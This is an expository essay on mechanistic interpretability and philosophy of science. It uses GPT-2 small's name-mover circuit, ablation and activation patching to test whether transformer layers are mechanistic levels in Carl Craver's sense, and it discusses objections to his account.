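# Mechanistic levels and architectural layers in neural networks

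## Layers, neurons, heads and circuits in a network

A neural network turns its input into an output through a fixed series of computing steps called layers. Philosophers of science place a working part of a thing at a lower *mechanistic level* than the thing itself. For example, the opening of a heart valve is at a lower level than the pumping of the heart. Both words suggest a stack, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who take trained networks apart to find out how they work, use the two side by side. Whether a network's layers are also levels in the philosophers' sense depends on what the network's parts are and how they fit together. Most mechanistic interpretability research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

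### One token's path through GPT-2 small

Researchers still study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, though it is much smaller than current models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, and about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

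In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as their test case. The natural continuation is "Mary". The network first replaces each token with a vector, here an ordered list of 768 numbers, called the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every later step reads from and adds to. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) likens it to a working memory. The sentence has fourteen tokens, counting the comma, so fourteen of these vectors pass through the network in parallel. The one to follow is the last, at the final "to", which initially encodes only that word and its position and contains no information about Mary.

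Each layer then makes two additions to it. In the attention step, the 12 heads bring in information from earlier positions in the sentence. In the step that engineers call the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, the network transforms the vector at each position separately, with no traffic between positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and the two steps as

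$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP therefore receives whatever the attention step of its own layer has just added. Both steps first rescale their input, which the equations leave out. After the twelfth layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the 768 numbers at the last position into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

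Each step adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the vector that reaches the output is the sum of the embedding and the contributions of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed much of this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers exchange information. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a late layer can directly use what an early one added. The embedding also has a direct route to the output. Elhage and colleagues think this route often carries simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

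The meaning of *layer* varies slightly. Elhage and colleagues call the attention step and the MLP step separate layers and the pair a residual block, but when GPT-2 small is said to have 12 layers, each layer is a pair. *Depth* is either the number of layers in a network or a layer's position in their order. GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers, is deeper than GPT-2 small, and within either network the tenth layer is deeper than the first. Depth matters because the heads in one layer run in parallel on the same input, so none can use another's output. A computation in which one head builds on another's output therefore needs at least two layers. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern (after A B C A B they favour C), developed only in models with two or more attention layers.

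### Heads, neurons and features

An *attention head* moves information between token positions. From the residual stream at each position it computes three short vectors, a query, a key and a value, which in GPT-2 small have 64 numbers each. To update position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position $t'$ up to and including $t$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

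$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

It then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream at $t$. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Researchers label heads by layer and number within the layer, counting both from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. At the final "to" of the test sentence, 9.9 and two similar heads attend mostly to "Mary" and add a vector that raises the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, they computed how often a name fed through each head's weights would come out among the five highest-scoring tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

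A *neuron* is a single unit inside an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in front of it, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed curve, and the outcome is one number, its activation:

$$z = \sigma(w \cdot h' + b).$$

The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by $z$ and adds the result to the stream. Barez and colleagues give the imaginary example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If raising or lowering that activation also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, the neuron represents blue. Real neurons are rarely this simple, and many respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection.

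That untidiness is one reason researchers speak of features. A *feature* is a pattern or direction in a network's activations that they take to represent something, and it may involve many neurons at once. For example, researchers found a direction for refusal in the residual stream, along which they could push a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues add that such a direction need not be the only place where the network encodes refusal. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means the internal pattern and sometimes the thing in the world it represents, such as a curve in a picture. This double use causes trouble because only the internal pattern could be part of the network.

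### Circuits and the experiments that find them

One run of a network from input to output forms a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs or neurons and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A *circuit* is a subgraph that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task consists of 26 of the 144 heads, drawn from every layer but one. Roughly, some of its heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to make the name movers attend less to "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name. The nodes of a circuit can be large or small. Wang and colleagues used whole heads and left out the MLPs, while other researchers build circuits from features.

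The evidence for a circuit comes from interfering with the network. *Ablation* removes a unit's contribution or replaces it with a constant. The crude method is to set the unit's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later units depend on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. A name-moving head ablated this way still contributes the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Removing the first layer's MLP reversed the model's average preference for the right name. Removing any other single MLP did little, but removing all eleven later MLPs together changed the right name's average lead from 3.56 to −1.1. Ablating units one at a time can therefore miss their joint effect.

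*Activation patching* copies a unit's activation from one run of a network into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) divides the method into three runs. For example, to test a head on a prompt whose correct answer is "Paris", the experimenter runs the prompt and stores the activations, runs a corrupted version with a different answer and records the output, then repeats the corrupted run with the head's stored output written in. If the probability of "Paris" rises again, the head carries something relevant to the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) expresses the recovery as a fraction, dividing the patch's increase in the correct answer's score by the difference between the clean and corrupted scores. If the score is 4 on the clean run, 0 on the corrupted run and 3 after the patch, the head has restored three quarters of the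 behaviour. Experimenters can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes the two directions because copying clean activations shows what restores a behaviour, while copying corrupted ones shows what breaks it.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches only the target directly, and all other heads and MLPs compute as usual from the inputs they now receive. It compares each patch with two controls, one that takes its activations from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens and one that patches randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. Without such comparisons, an experimenter could credit a head with an effect that almost any disturbance would have produced.

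### Two senses of "above"

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, one nerve cell releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors and so change the voltage of the next cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition, widely adopted by philosophers, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, through their organisation, are responsible for some phenomenon. A circuit looks like a good candidate for a mechanism, and Williams and colleagues think that interpretability researchers seek mechanistic explanations in this sense. A transformer's components are organised, even though the residual stream sums their contributions, because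 what the name movers add depends on what earlier heads have already added.

"Above" means different things in "layer 20 is above layer 3" and "the model is above its heads". Both are true of GPT-2 medium, but the first puts two steps of a sequence in order, while the second relates a whole to its parts. Diagrams make the two meanings easy to confuse. Engineers usually draw a transformer with the input at the bottom and the output at the top, so later layers sit higher on the page. The standard philosophers' drawing of a mechanism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces, is also vertical, but it puts the whole engaged in its behaviour at the top and the working parts beneath it.

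"Higher-level" can have at least four meanings in this literature. It may mean *later*, as when people speak of a network's higher layers. It may mean *larger*, as when *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports patching "at multiple levels", where the levels are the outputs of whole layers, single heads and MLPs. It may mean *more abstract*, as when Barez and colleagues use "higher-level variables" for the quantities in a simplified account of what the network computes, such as "the name that occurs only once". The distinction between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it, which the neuroscientist David Marr made famous, belongs with this meaning. Finally, it may mean *composed of* the lower-level things, a meaning that Craver's account of mechanistic levels makes precise.

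A head is a part of the model, but layer 3 is not a part of layer 20. Layer 20 has its own heads and neurons, and layer 3 finishes its computation before layer 20 begins, so explaining how layer 20 works by looking at its parts would not involve layer 3 or its heads. The residual stream leaving layer 20 does include what layer 3 added, as one term in a sum. But that term is part of the vector that the layers pass along, not part of layer 20 itself.

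Later layers are not reliably more abstract. Barez and colleagues recall early work on image classifiers in which the first layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns, and that picture has shaped how people talk about depth since. GPT-2 small fits it poorly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) catalogues the apparent roles of its heads. One head in the first layer seems to track long-range context, such as whether the text is a headline or a list, while roles in the last layer include grammatical adjustments and the completion of capital letters. These labels are suggestive at best, because they rest on inspecting a handful of features for each head.

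Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of a "considerable danger of equivocation" between levels of mechanisms and other notions of level, such as size scales or degrees of complexity. Neural network terminology adds another source of confusion. Engineers use "higher" and "deeper" interchangeably for late layers, while philosophers describing a mechanism use "deeper" to mean further down, from the whole to its parts.

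## Craver's levels of mechanisms and the objections to them

Carl Craver, a philosopher of science at Washington University in St. Louis, set out his account of mechanistic levels at length in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book about explanation in neuroscience. *Levels* (2015) gives a shorter version and distinguishes this meaning of "level" from the many others.

### Three questions about any ranking

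The word "level" applies to any set of items that can be ranked. Seniors are at a higher level than juniors in an American high school, and cells are at a higher level than molecules, but the two rankings have nothing else in common. Craver therefore asks three questions about any use of the word. The *relata question* is what kinds of item are being ranked. The *relations question* is what makes one item higher or lower than another. The *placement question* is what makes two items belong to the same level. For the high school, the answers are students, the years of schooling they have completed, and being in the same year.

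In 1958, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed a well-known division of nature into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. Things at one level are the parts of things at the next, and each level has its own science. Craver calls this picture a layer cake and finds it far too simple. Camillo Golgi stained nerve cells with silver nitrate to see their structure, and Alan Hodgkin studied electrical signals in the giant axon of the squid. Both worked on cells, so the layer cake places their work at the same level. But because they wanted to explain different things, they would have divided the cell into different parts. Golgi would have named its visible structures, while Hodgkin would have named membranes, voltage gradients and the conductances that let ions through.

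The following table gives the answers for four kinds of level that people easily mix up.

| Kind of level | What the ranking applies to | What makes one item higher | What puts two items at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | It is larger | Similar size |
| Oppenheim and Putnam's strata | Types of object | Things of that type consist of things of the lower type | Membership of the same stratum |
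| Realization | Descriptions or properties of one system | The lower one implements it | For Marr, answering the same kind of question about the system |
| Mechanisms | Activities and properties of wholes and their working parts | The lower one is a component in it | Almost nothing |

Levels of processing, which rank units by their position upstream or downstream in a flow of information, are different again.

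Levels of realization need the most care because people often describe neural networks in terms of algorithms and hardware. David Marr distinguished the computation a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Craver reads these as three descriptions of the same system, so the algorithm is neither a part nor a stage of the computation. The context can even change which computation an algorithm implements. Since $\log(a/b) = \log a - \log b$, a device that can only subtract will perform division if its inputs and outputs are logarithms. The subtraction is the whole division process under another description, not a part of it as a valve is part of a heart.

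### Components and the relevance filter

Suppose a whole S is engaged in an activity, which Craver writes as $\psi$-ing, and a thing X is engaged in its own activity, $\varphi$-ing. X's $\varphi$-ing is at a lower mechanistic level than S's $\psi$-ing if and only if X's $\varphi$-ing is a component in S's $\psi$-ing. A component is a *relevant* part of the whole activity in space and time. If S is the heart and $\psi$-ing is pumping, X could be a valve and $\varphi$-ing its opening.

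The definition ranks activities and properties, and includes objects as the things that act. Craver remarks that scientists explain why an elephant has large ears or how it circulates its blood, not the elephant itself. The definition also applies repeatedly, since the valve's opening has components too. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), which applies this philosophy to explainable AI, adds that such a hierarchy is finite in practice because researchers stop at parts that their discipline treats as fundamental or unproblematic. The bottom of the hierarchy therefore depends partly on their interests.

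Craver requires components to be relevant to what the mechanism does because parthood alone is too permissive. Mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes, would accept four equal slabs as the parts of a dog. It would also identify a hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) with a bust of the Dalai Lama made of the same cells, because it holds that objects with all the same parts are the same object. Neither result is useful in biology, since the slabs are not functional units and the bust does not support memory.

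The filter also resolves a puzzle about parts of parts. Eric is part of a championship pool team, and his hair is part of Eric, but his hair is not part of the team. Craver replaces the objects with activities. Eric's shot is a component of the team's victory, and the contraction of his arm muscles is a component of the shot, so the contraction contributes to the victory. His hair is excluded because it contributes nothing to the shot. Parts of parts therefore remain parts as long as the investigator sticks to one top-level activity and asks at each step what contributes to it.

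For working purposes, Craver counts a part as relevant to a behaviour if it is a necessary member of some collection of parts that together suffice for the behaviour, although the part alone does not suffice and another collection might also suffice. Allowing for other collections matters in systems with spare capacity. If two pumps are draining a cellar and either could keep it dry, switching one off changes nothing visible. Each pump is still relevant, because it belongs to a collection (itself, its pipe, its power supply) that suffices and would fail without it. The weak effects of ablating single late MLPs in GPT-2 small may have a similar explanation.

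### Aggregates and mechanisms

Parts can contribute to a whole in two ways. In an aggregate, the property of the whole is a sum of the parts' properties, as with the mass of a sand pile:

$$m_{\text{pile}} = \sum_i m_i.$$

Adding a grain to a heap raises the heap's mass by the mass of that grain, and swapping two grains leaves the mass unchanged. The current through an ion channel is similarly a sum of the charges that individual ions carry. Such properties do not depend on how the parts are organised.

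The behaviour of a mechanism depends on its organisation, meaning the positions of its parts, the order and rates at which they act, and how they affect one another. Rearranging the cells of a hippocampus into a bust would preserve its mass but destroy its ability to process information. Removing a part can also change the whole disproportionately, as removing the heart from a body does. Craver's smallest example is a pair of toothpicks, one laid across the other, which can act as a lever although neither can do so alone.

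He treats the distinction as a spectrum. Pure aggregates are rare, and a single mechanism usually involves both aggregate and organisational contributions. The flow of ions across a nerve cell's membrane is close to the aggregate end, while the activity of grid cells, which help an animal to track its location, depends on precise relations among many cells. A transformer is also mixed, because its final residual stream is a sum whose terms depend on the network's organisation.

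Craver holds that a mechanism is more than the sum of its parts in a "banal" sense. The whole does things that no part can do alone, and the organised parts explain how. He contrasts this with what he calls spooky emergence, in which the parts and their organisation cannot explain a new property even in principle. Such properties, if any exist, would not be at a higher mechanistic level than anything, because mechanistic levels exist only where there is an explanation by components.

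### From the maze to the receptor

Craver's main example is spatial memory in an animal such as a rat learning to run efficiently through a maze. That whole activity is the top level. One of its components is the activity of the hippocampus, which researchers think forms a kind of map of locations and orientations within the maze. The next level down is *long-term potentiation* (LTP) at the synapses between pyramidal cells, a type of nerve cell in the hippocampus. A synapse is the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, and in LTP, rapid, repeated stimulation makes it transmit more strongly afterwards. One level below LTP are the NMDA receptors, channel proteins in the receiving cell that open when LTP is induced. Further levels could cover the chemistry of these proteins.

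Each step down follows one component and leaves out others. The hippocampus is one of several components of maze learning, and NMDA receptors are one of very many components of LTP. Each lower item is included because it contributes to the one above. A blood vessel in the hippocampus is also inside the animal, but it would be included only if it were shown to make such a contribution.

Size and speed follow the order of levels but do not define it. A component can be no larger than the whole it helps make up, and its activity can last no longer. The binding of the transmitter glutamate, for example, takes up only part of the time the receptor is active. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, make the same point about the light-sensitive cells of the eye, whose pigment absorbs light faster than the cell can change its voltage.

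The synapse shows why a component need not match a structural unit. It consists of the end of one cell, a piece of the next cell and the gap between them, so it is not a cell, a part of one cell or a group of whole cells. An anatomist who listed only cells and their internal structures would miss it. Craver holds that the three pieces form a unit because of what they do together, since the first cell releases transmitter that crosses the gap and acts on the second.

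This freedom matters for neural networks because engineers divide a transformer into layers, heads and neurons before training begins, and Craver's definition does not guarantee that the working parts of the trained network will follow those divisions. A component might be a single head, or it might include pieces of several heads in different layers. A named unit with a clear boundary might not be a component of the behaviour in question.

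### Levels belong to one phenomenon

A series of levels like the one from maze to receptor starts from a particular activity, and its levels make sense only relative to that activity. It is therefore pointless to ask whether the hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than a nephron, one of the kidney's filtering units, because neither is a component of the other. Similarly, Craver notes that a puffin's heart is part of the puffin but is not at a lower mechanistic level than an elephant, even though elephants also have hearts. The number of levels varies from one phenomenon to another, and researchers have to discover it in each case.

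People forget this when they move from particular things to types of thing. A particular pyramidal cell may be at a lower level than the hippocampus that contains it, relative to some activity to which the cell contributes. "Pyramidal cells are at a lower level than hippocampi" is too general, because some pyramidal cells are in other parts of the brain. "Cells are at a lower level than organs" returns to the layer-cake view. Likewise, "Heads are at a lower level than models" is at best shorthand for many claims about particular heads and particular behaviours. Head 9.9 may be a component in how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences without being a component in everything else the model does.

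On Craver's account, "same level" has almost no content. Two activities are at the same mechanistic level only if both are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other. If the rat's visual system and hippocampus are both components in maze learning and neither is a component in the other, they may count as being at the same level. But an NMDA receptor in the hippocampus is also a component in maze learning, and neither it nor the visual system is a component in the other. So the visual system can also be at the same level as a receptor two steps below the hippocampus. The philosopher Lindley Darden first raised a case of this form. Craver accepts the result and says it is a problem only for people who expect every item to have a unique level.

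In a commentary on the essay, Denis Martin insisted on a more robust notion of being "at" a level, and Craver replied in *Mechanisms and Emergence*. Martin's expectation probably owes something to the history of the word "level", which people once used for a flat landing in a building. Everything on the third floor of a building is at the same level. Craver's levels place a whole above its components, but they don't group things into shared levels as floors do.

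### Why parts do not cause their wholes

Craver and Bechtel argue that "cause" is the wrong word for the relation between a mechanism and one of its own components, as when people say that a molecule causes a behaviour or that a decision causes nerve cells to fire. In their example, the top level is the eye turning light into a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. Part of that process takes place in the rod cells of the retina, where light changes a pigment called rhodopsin. This starts a chain of reactions that closes sodium channels and changes the cell's voltage. The change in rhodopsin causes the rod's electrical signal, but it does not cause the eye's conversion of light into signals, because it is one stage of that conversion.

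Several common assumptions about causation support them. Most theories since Hume require a cause and its effect to be wholly distinct, and a part is not distinct from its whole. Some theories treat causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity such as charge, but a component's charge is already part of the whole's charge, so there is nothing to transfer. Causation also normally runs one way. The sun's height determines the length of a shadow, not the reverse. But a change in a component is also a change in the mechanism, and a change in the mechanism is a change in at least some of its components. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of these arguments is decisive, and philosophers have disputed several of the assumptions. Together, though, the arguments make the ordinary reading of "the part caused the whole" hard to maintain.

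The restriction does not depend on size. It does not rule out a virus infecting an elephant or a planet pulling a molecule into its atmosphere, because the virus is not a component of the elephant's activities and the drifting molecule is not yet part of the planet.

Ordinary speech still seems to allow exceptions. It sounds natural to say that spark plugs cause an engine to run, and Craver traces this to an ambiguity. "Long-term potentiation" can mean the whole process, from rapid stimulation of a synapse to its strengthening, or the product, the stronger synapse. The opening of NMDA receptors is a cause of the product and a component of the process. If an experimenter skips the stimulation and strengthens the synapse by opening the receptors directly, the experimenter has caused the product but not the whole process, because its early stages never took place. Craver allows that causal language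 looks more appropriate when the process is already under way and the experimenter enhances one step, since that alters the relation between input and output.

Activation patching fits this description closely. The patched head is a step in the middle of the computation and a cause of the final scores. It is also a component of the whole computation, from the prompt to the next token. The sentence "this head causes the model to name Mary" does not distinguish causing the scores from being part of the computation.

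Craver and Bechtel propose replacing causes that run up or down between levels with *mechanistically mediated effects*, which combine ordinary causal relations with the relation between a whole and its components. For example, a flash of light causes the eye to respond, and part of that response consists in changes to rhodopsin, a pigment in the eye. One can then say, loosely, that the eye's response changed its pigment. But the light caused the response and each stage of it caused the next, and the eye as a whole did not also act on its own molecules.

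In *The Philosopher's Error*, Amin notes that defenders and critics of mechanistic levels alike reject downward causation, and disagrees with them. Amin argues that a whole can stand in relations other than composition, including constraint. As a rough illustration, the rigid shape of a rolling wheel limits the paths its molecules can take. Craver and Bechtel could answer that the molecules hold one another in place, so the constraint reduces to causes among components. It is less clear whether this answer works for every kind of constraint, and they themselves admit that their arguments are not decisive.

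### Are composition and scale enough?

Markus Eronen's *No Levels, No Problems* (2022, first published in 2013) is the most direct attack on Craver's account. It argues that the account has no plausible criterion for being at the same level and is incompatible with Craver and Bechtel's own treatment of downward causation.

Craver and Bechtel write that causal relations are exclusively *intralevel*, which ought to mean that a cause and its effect are at the same level. By Craver's condition, two activities are at the same level only if they are components in the same mechanism. These claims conflict when a lamp shines into an eye and causes the eye to respond. The lamp is not a component in the eye's mechanism, so its shining and the eye's response are not at the same level, and an ordinary case of causation is not intralevel. One could invent a larger mechanism that contains both lamp and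 eye, but any cause and effect could be made to share a mechanism in this way.

Craver's 2015 essay makes a repair possible by stating the claim negatively, saying that things at *different* levels do not interact causally. The lamp's effect on the eye is consistent with this, because the lamp is neither above nor below the eye. But the term "intralevel" then becomes unnecessary, and the claim reduces to saying that a whole and its own components do not cause one another. One can state that without mentioning levels, which is close to Eronen's view that neuroscience needs no special notion of levels and can manage with better-defined notions such as composition and scale. In a later paper, *Levels of Organization*, he traces the idea of compositional levels back to the British emergentists of the early twentieth century and proposes a "deflationary" account of it.

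Eronen is right that the word "level" is dispensable. His case is weaker if composition means plain parthood, because the slabs of dog and Eric's hair would then count as components. The relevance filter has to stay, and composition with that filter is what Craver means by levels of mechanisms. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a separate word is worth having. "Level" conveys that the relation repeats, so that components have components of their own, and Craver thinks this search for mechanisms within mechanisms guides much of biology. But the word also suggests something like the floors of a building, which his account does not provide.

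What we call the relation does not affect the answers to substantive questions about a neural network, such as whether a particular head is a component in a particular behaviour. Eronen's distinction between composition and scale is also useful. A head is smaller than a layer, but its size alone does not make it a working part of anything the layer does.

### Explanations, circuits and perspectives

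Other sceptics object to levels of explanation more generally. Antireductionists hold, roughly, that a good explanation in biology or psychology need not be replaced by one from physics, and they often put this by saying that explanations come in levels. In *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels*, Potochnik (2023) thinks they should stop. She grants that the idea captures important features of how scientists explain things, but says it misrepresents how different explanations relate to one another, makes the possible explanations look fewer than they are, and hides how the choice among them varies with the research project. For example, a rat's training and the evolutionary history of its species can both explain why it turns left in a maze, but neither explanation is above or below the other.

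Much of this criticism does not apply to Craver's account. He ranks activities, not explanations, and argues at length in *Levels* that neither sciences nor theories correspond to levels in nature. *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels*, a talk from a 2022 conference, explores the broader proposal that scientists and philosophers stop appealing to levels in all but the most specific and narrow uses. Craver could reply that his is one of those uses. *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism* bases its argument on recent laboratory techniques. The traditional scheme it aims to replace is largely Oppenheim and Putnam's, which Craver also rejected.

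A more specific challenge comes from research on memory, the field of Craver's own example. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a paper on the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, treats circuits, ensembles and networks of nerve cells as coarse-grained models of a complex system. These structures overlap, affect one another causally and cut across several compositional levels, an arrangement the paper calls a *heterarchy*. If this account is right, a tidy diagram of organs, tissues and cells misrepresents how memory works.

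Overlap by itself does not harm the account. One cell can be a component in two circuits, and a working part can cut across cells, as a synapse does. A large structure can also affect a small one, since Craver's levels do not depend on size. The account would fail for a case in which a circuit and its supposed component interact as separate things, each causing changes in the other. Then either the smaller thing is not a component in that activity or Craver and Bechtel are wrong about causation. Heterarchy therefore challenges claims that particular items nest more than it challenges the definition of nesting.

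*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* raises a deeper objection, which starts from Craver's own view of functions. He is a perspectivalist, which means he thinks a part has its function only relative to what an investigator wants to explain. A physiologist treats pumping blood as the heart's function, while someone building a heartbeat detector might be interested only in its thumping noise. In mechanistic explanation, investigators assign functions to the mechanism and its parts, and use them to decide what the mechanism is. The paper argues that if functions depend on perspective, the levels of a hierarchy must too, so Craver cannot also hold that such hierarchies exist independently of perspective.

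The paper's example is ephaptic coupling, in which nerve cells influence their neighbours through the electric fields they produce, without using synapses. These fields can look like a by-product when explaining synaptic transmission, but they are the means by which ephaptic coupling works, and the receptors that are central to synaptic transmission may not matter for it. The same tissue therefore yields two sets of components and two hierarchies, neither contained in the other.

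Craver already accepts half of this. He holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism *of* some phenomenon and that the levels in one system need not map onto those in another. He can add that investigators choose the phenomenon, but which parts contribute to it is then a matter of fact. NMDA receptors are relevant to LTP whatever view anyone takes of them. This seems enough to defend the reality of each hierarchy. It does not show that any hierarchy is privileged, so a realist who wants nature itself to pick out the levels would need another argument. Wang and colleagues chose a task and then looked for the 26 heads that perform it. If they had chosen a different task, they would have looked for the heads that contribute to that one. A claim that some unit in a neural network is at a lower level than the model is therefore incomplete without specifying the behaviour.

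### Pluralism, waves and trees

Craver's general reply to the sceptics is pluralism. In *Levels* he argues that a proposal to give up level talk is about as likely to win converts as one to give up metaphors of weight or containment. His abstract for *Defending Levels*, a talk at the 2022 conference, calls the elimination of levels an "over-reaction" to a real problem, which is that claims about one kind of level often fail to follow from claims about another, even when the two kinds seem closely related. He would let different kinds of level talk serve different purposes and use the three questions to find out which kind is in play. He does not think that anything goes, since a speaker who cannot answer the relata and relations questions has not yet said anything definite.

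The pluralist reply is more persuasive against people who want to ban the word "level" than against Eronen, who asks what mechanistic levels add once the relation of composition is clear. Pluralism permits the word without showing that it is useful in a given case.

Craver defended levels again in *Defending levels by trading waves for trees*, published in *Synthese* in 2025. The waves and trees recall two 1976 diagrams by the philosopher William Wimsatt that Craver had compared in *Levels*. The tree puts wholes above their parts, and it branches because different kinds of whole have different kinds of part. The waves plot how regular and predictable things are at each size, and the peaks are the levels. Wimsatt conjectured that in our world the peaks are sharp for atoms and become lower and broader for larger things. Craver treats this as an untested empirical hypothesis about size, and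 points out that the waves do not track composition, because large animals do not generally consist of smaller ones.

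## Whether layers are mechanistic levels or levels of processing

In a footnote to *Levels*, Craver separates levels of processing from levels of mechanisms. His example is the early visual system, where signals pass from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) and then to the primary visual cortex. In this ranking, the retina is the lowest or shallowest level and the cortex is higher or deeper. The items ranked are processing units such as brain regions, and one is higher than another because it lies downstream in the flow of information, which is a causal relation. Levels of organisation, which for Craver include levels of mechanisms, are not earlier or later than one another.

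He is writing about brains, but engineers use nearly the same vocabulary for transformers, and his distinction carries over with little change.

### From layer 5 to layer 6

Neither layer 5 nor layer 6 of GPT-2 small is a part of the other, so neither meets the parthood condition for being at a lower mechanistic level than the other. There is therefore no need to consider whether either layer is relevant to the other.

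Causation gives a separate argument that layers are not mechanistic levels. If an experimenter changes the output of layer 5, the input to layer 6 changes, and usually the output of layer 6 does too. Changing the output of layer 6 does not affect layer 5 in that run. A whole and its part would change together, and neither would cause the other. For example, saying a whole sentence does not cause the saying of its first half, an example Craver takes from the philosopher David Lewis. Layers 5 and 6 do not overlap in this way, so layer 5 can be an ordinary cause of what happens in layer 6.

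The order of the layers holds only within a single run. When a model generates text, it picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again, so the last layer in one run affects the first layer in the next. Craver sets aside a similar complication in the visual system, where the cortex also sends signals back towards the eye. These loops make it harder to call one layer "upstream" of another, but they do not make the last layer part of the first.

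A layer's number is also only a rough guide to the flow of information, because a layer can read directly from any earlier one. Multiplying the weights with which an early layer writes by the weights with which a later one reads gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, $W_I^{\text{later}} W_O^{\text{earlier}}$, which describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. If this product is close to zero for layers 5 and 6 but large for layers 2 and 6, then layer 6 takes information directly from layer 2 and almost none from layer 5. Which layers influence which therefore depends on training as well as on the architecture.

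The same footnote describes levels of control, which rank agents by who directs whom, as majors direct corporals. Psychologists use "executive function" in this sense. Here too the parties are distinct, so one can act on the other. Some parts of a transformer arguably control others. In the Mary-and-John circuit, earlier heads steer the name movers away from "John". But within one run only an earlier layer can steer a later one, so a ranking by control would put the early layers on top, whereas engineers call the later layers "higher". A late layer can at most cancel an earlier one's contribution. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in heads and neurons that seem to read information from the residual stream and write back its negative.

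### Layers as parts of the model

GPT-2 small consists largely of its twelve layers, so each layer that contributes to a behaviour is one level below the model's performance of that behaviour. This does not put any layer above another, just as two valves can both be parts of a heart without either being part of the other. The layers are therefore at the same level in Craver's weak sense, but so are layer 5 and head 9.9, because neither is a component of the other.

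Placing layers one level below the model's behaviour assumes that no level lies between them. If the first four layers together did one identifiable job, that block would be a component of the model's behaviour and its layers would be components of the block. Blocks of layers can nest in this way, but single layers cannot.

A layer also has to pass the relevance test, and it may not pass as a unit. Williams and colleagues observe that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to match functionally meaningful roles. There is little reason to expect a layer to do better, since it groups many of these parts together and engineers chose the grouping before training. The Mary-and-John circuit uses, on average, between two and three of the twelve heads in each layer it draws on. For that task, an attention layer looks more like a set of heads that includes a few components than a single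 component.

Surveys of the field add another ranking, based on the resolution of the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists neurons, layers and modules as examples of model components and calls the choice among them granularity. A layer is coarser than a neuron. This ranking agrees with containment when the neuron belongs to the layer, but it does not place layer 5 above or below layer 6, since both are equally coarse.

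### Nested functions and nested parts

Mathematicians write a three-layer network as a composition of functions:

$$y = f_3(f_2(f_1(x))).$$

When layers are written as $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, each function's brackets contain its input, not parts of its mechanism. Suppose $f_1$ adds 1, $f_2$ doubles and $f_3$ subtracts 3. Starting from 4, the steps give 5, 10 and 7. The doubling produces the 10 from which $f_3$ subtracts 3, but it is not part of the subtraction.

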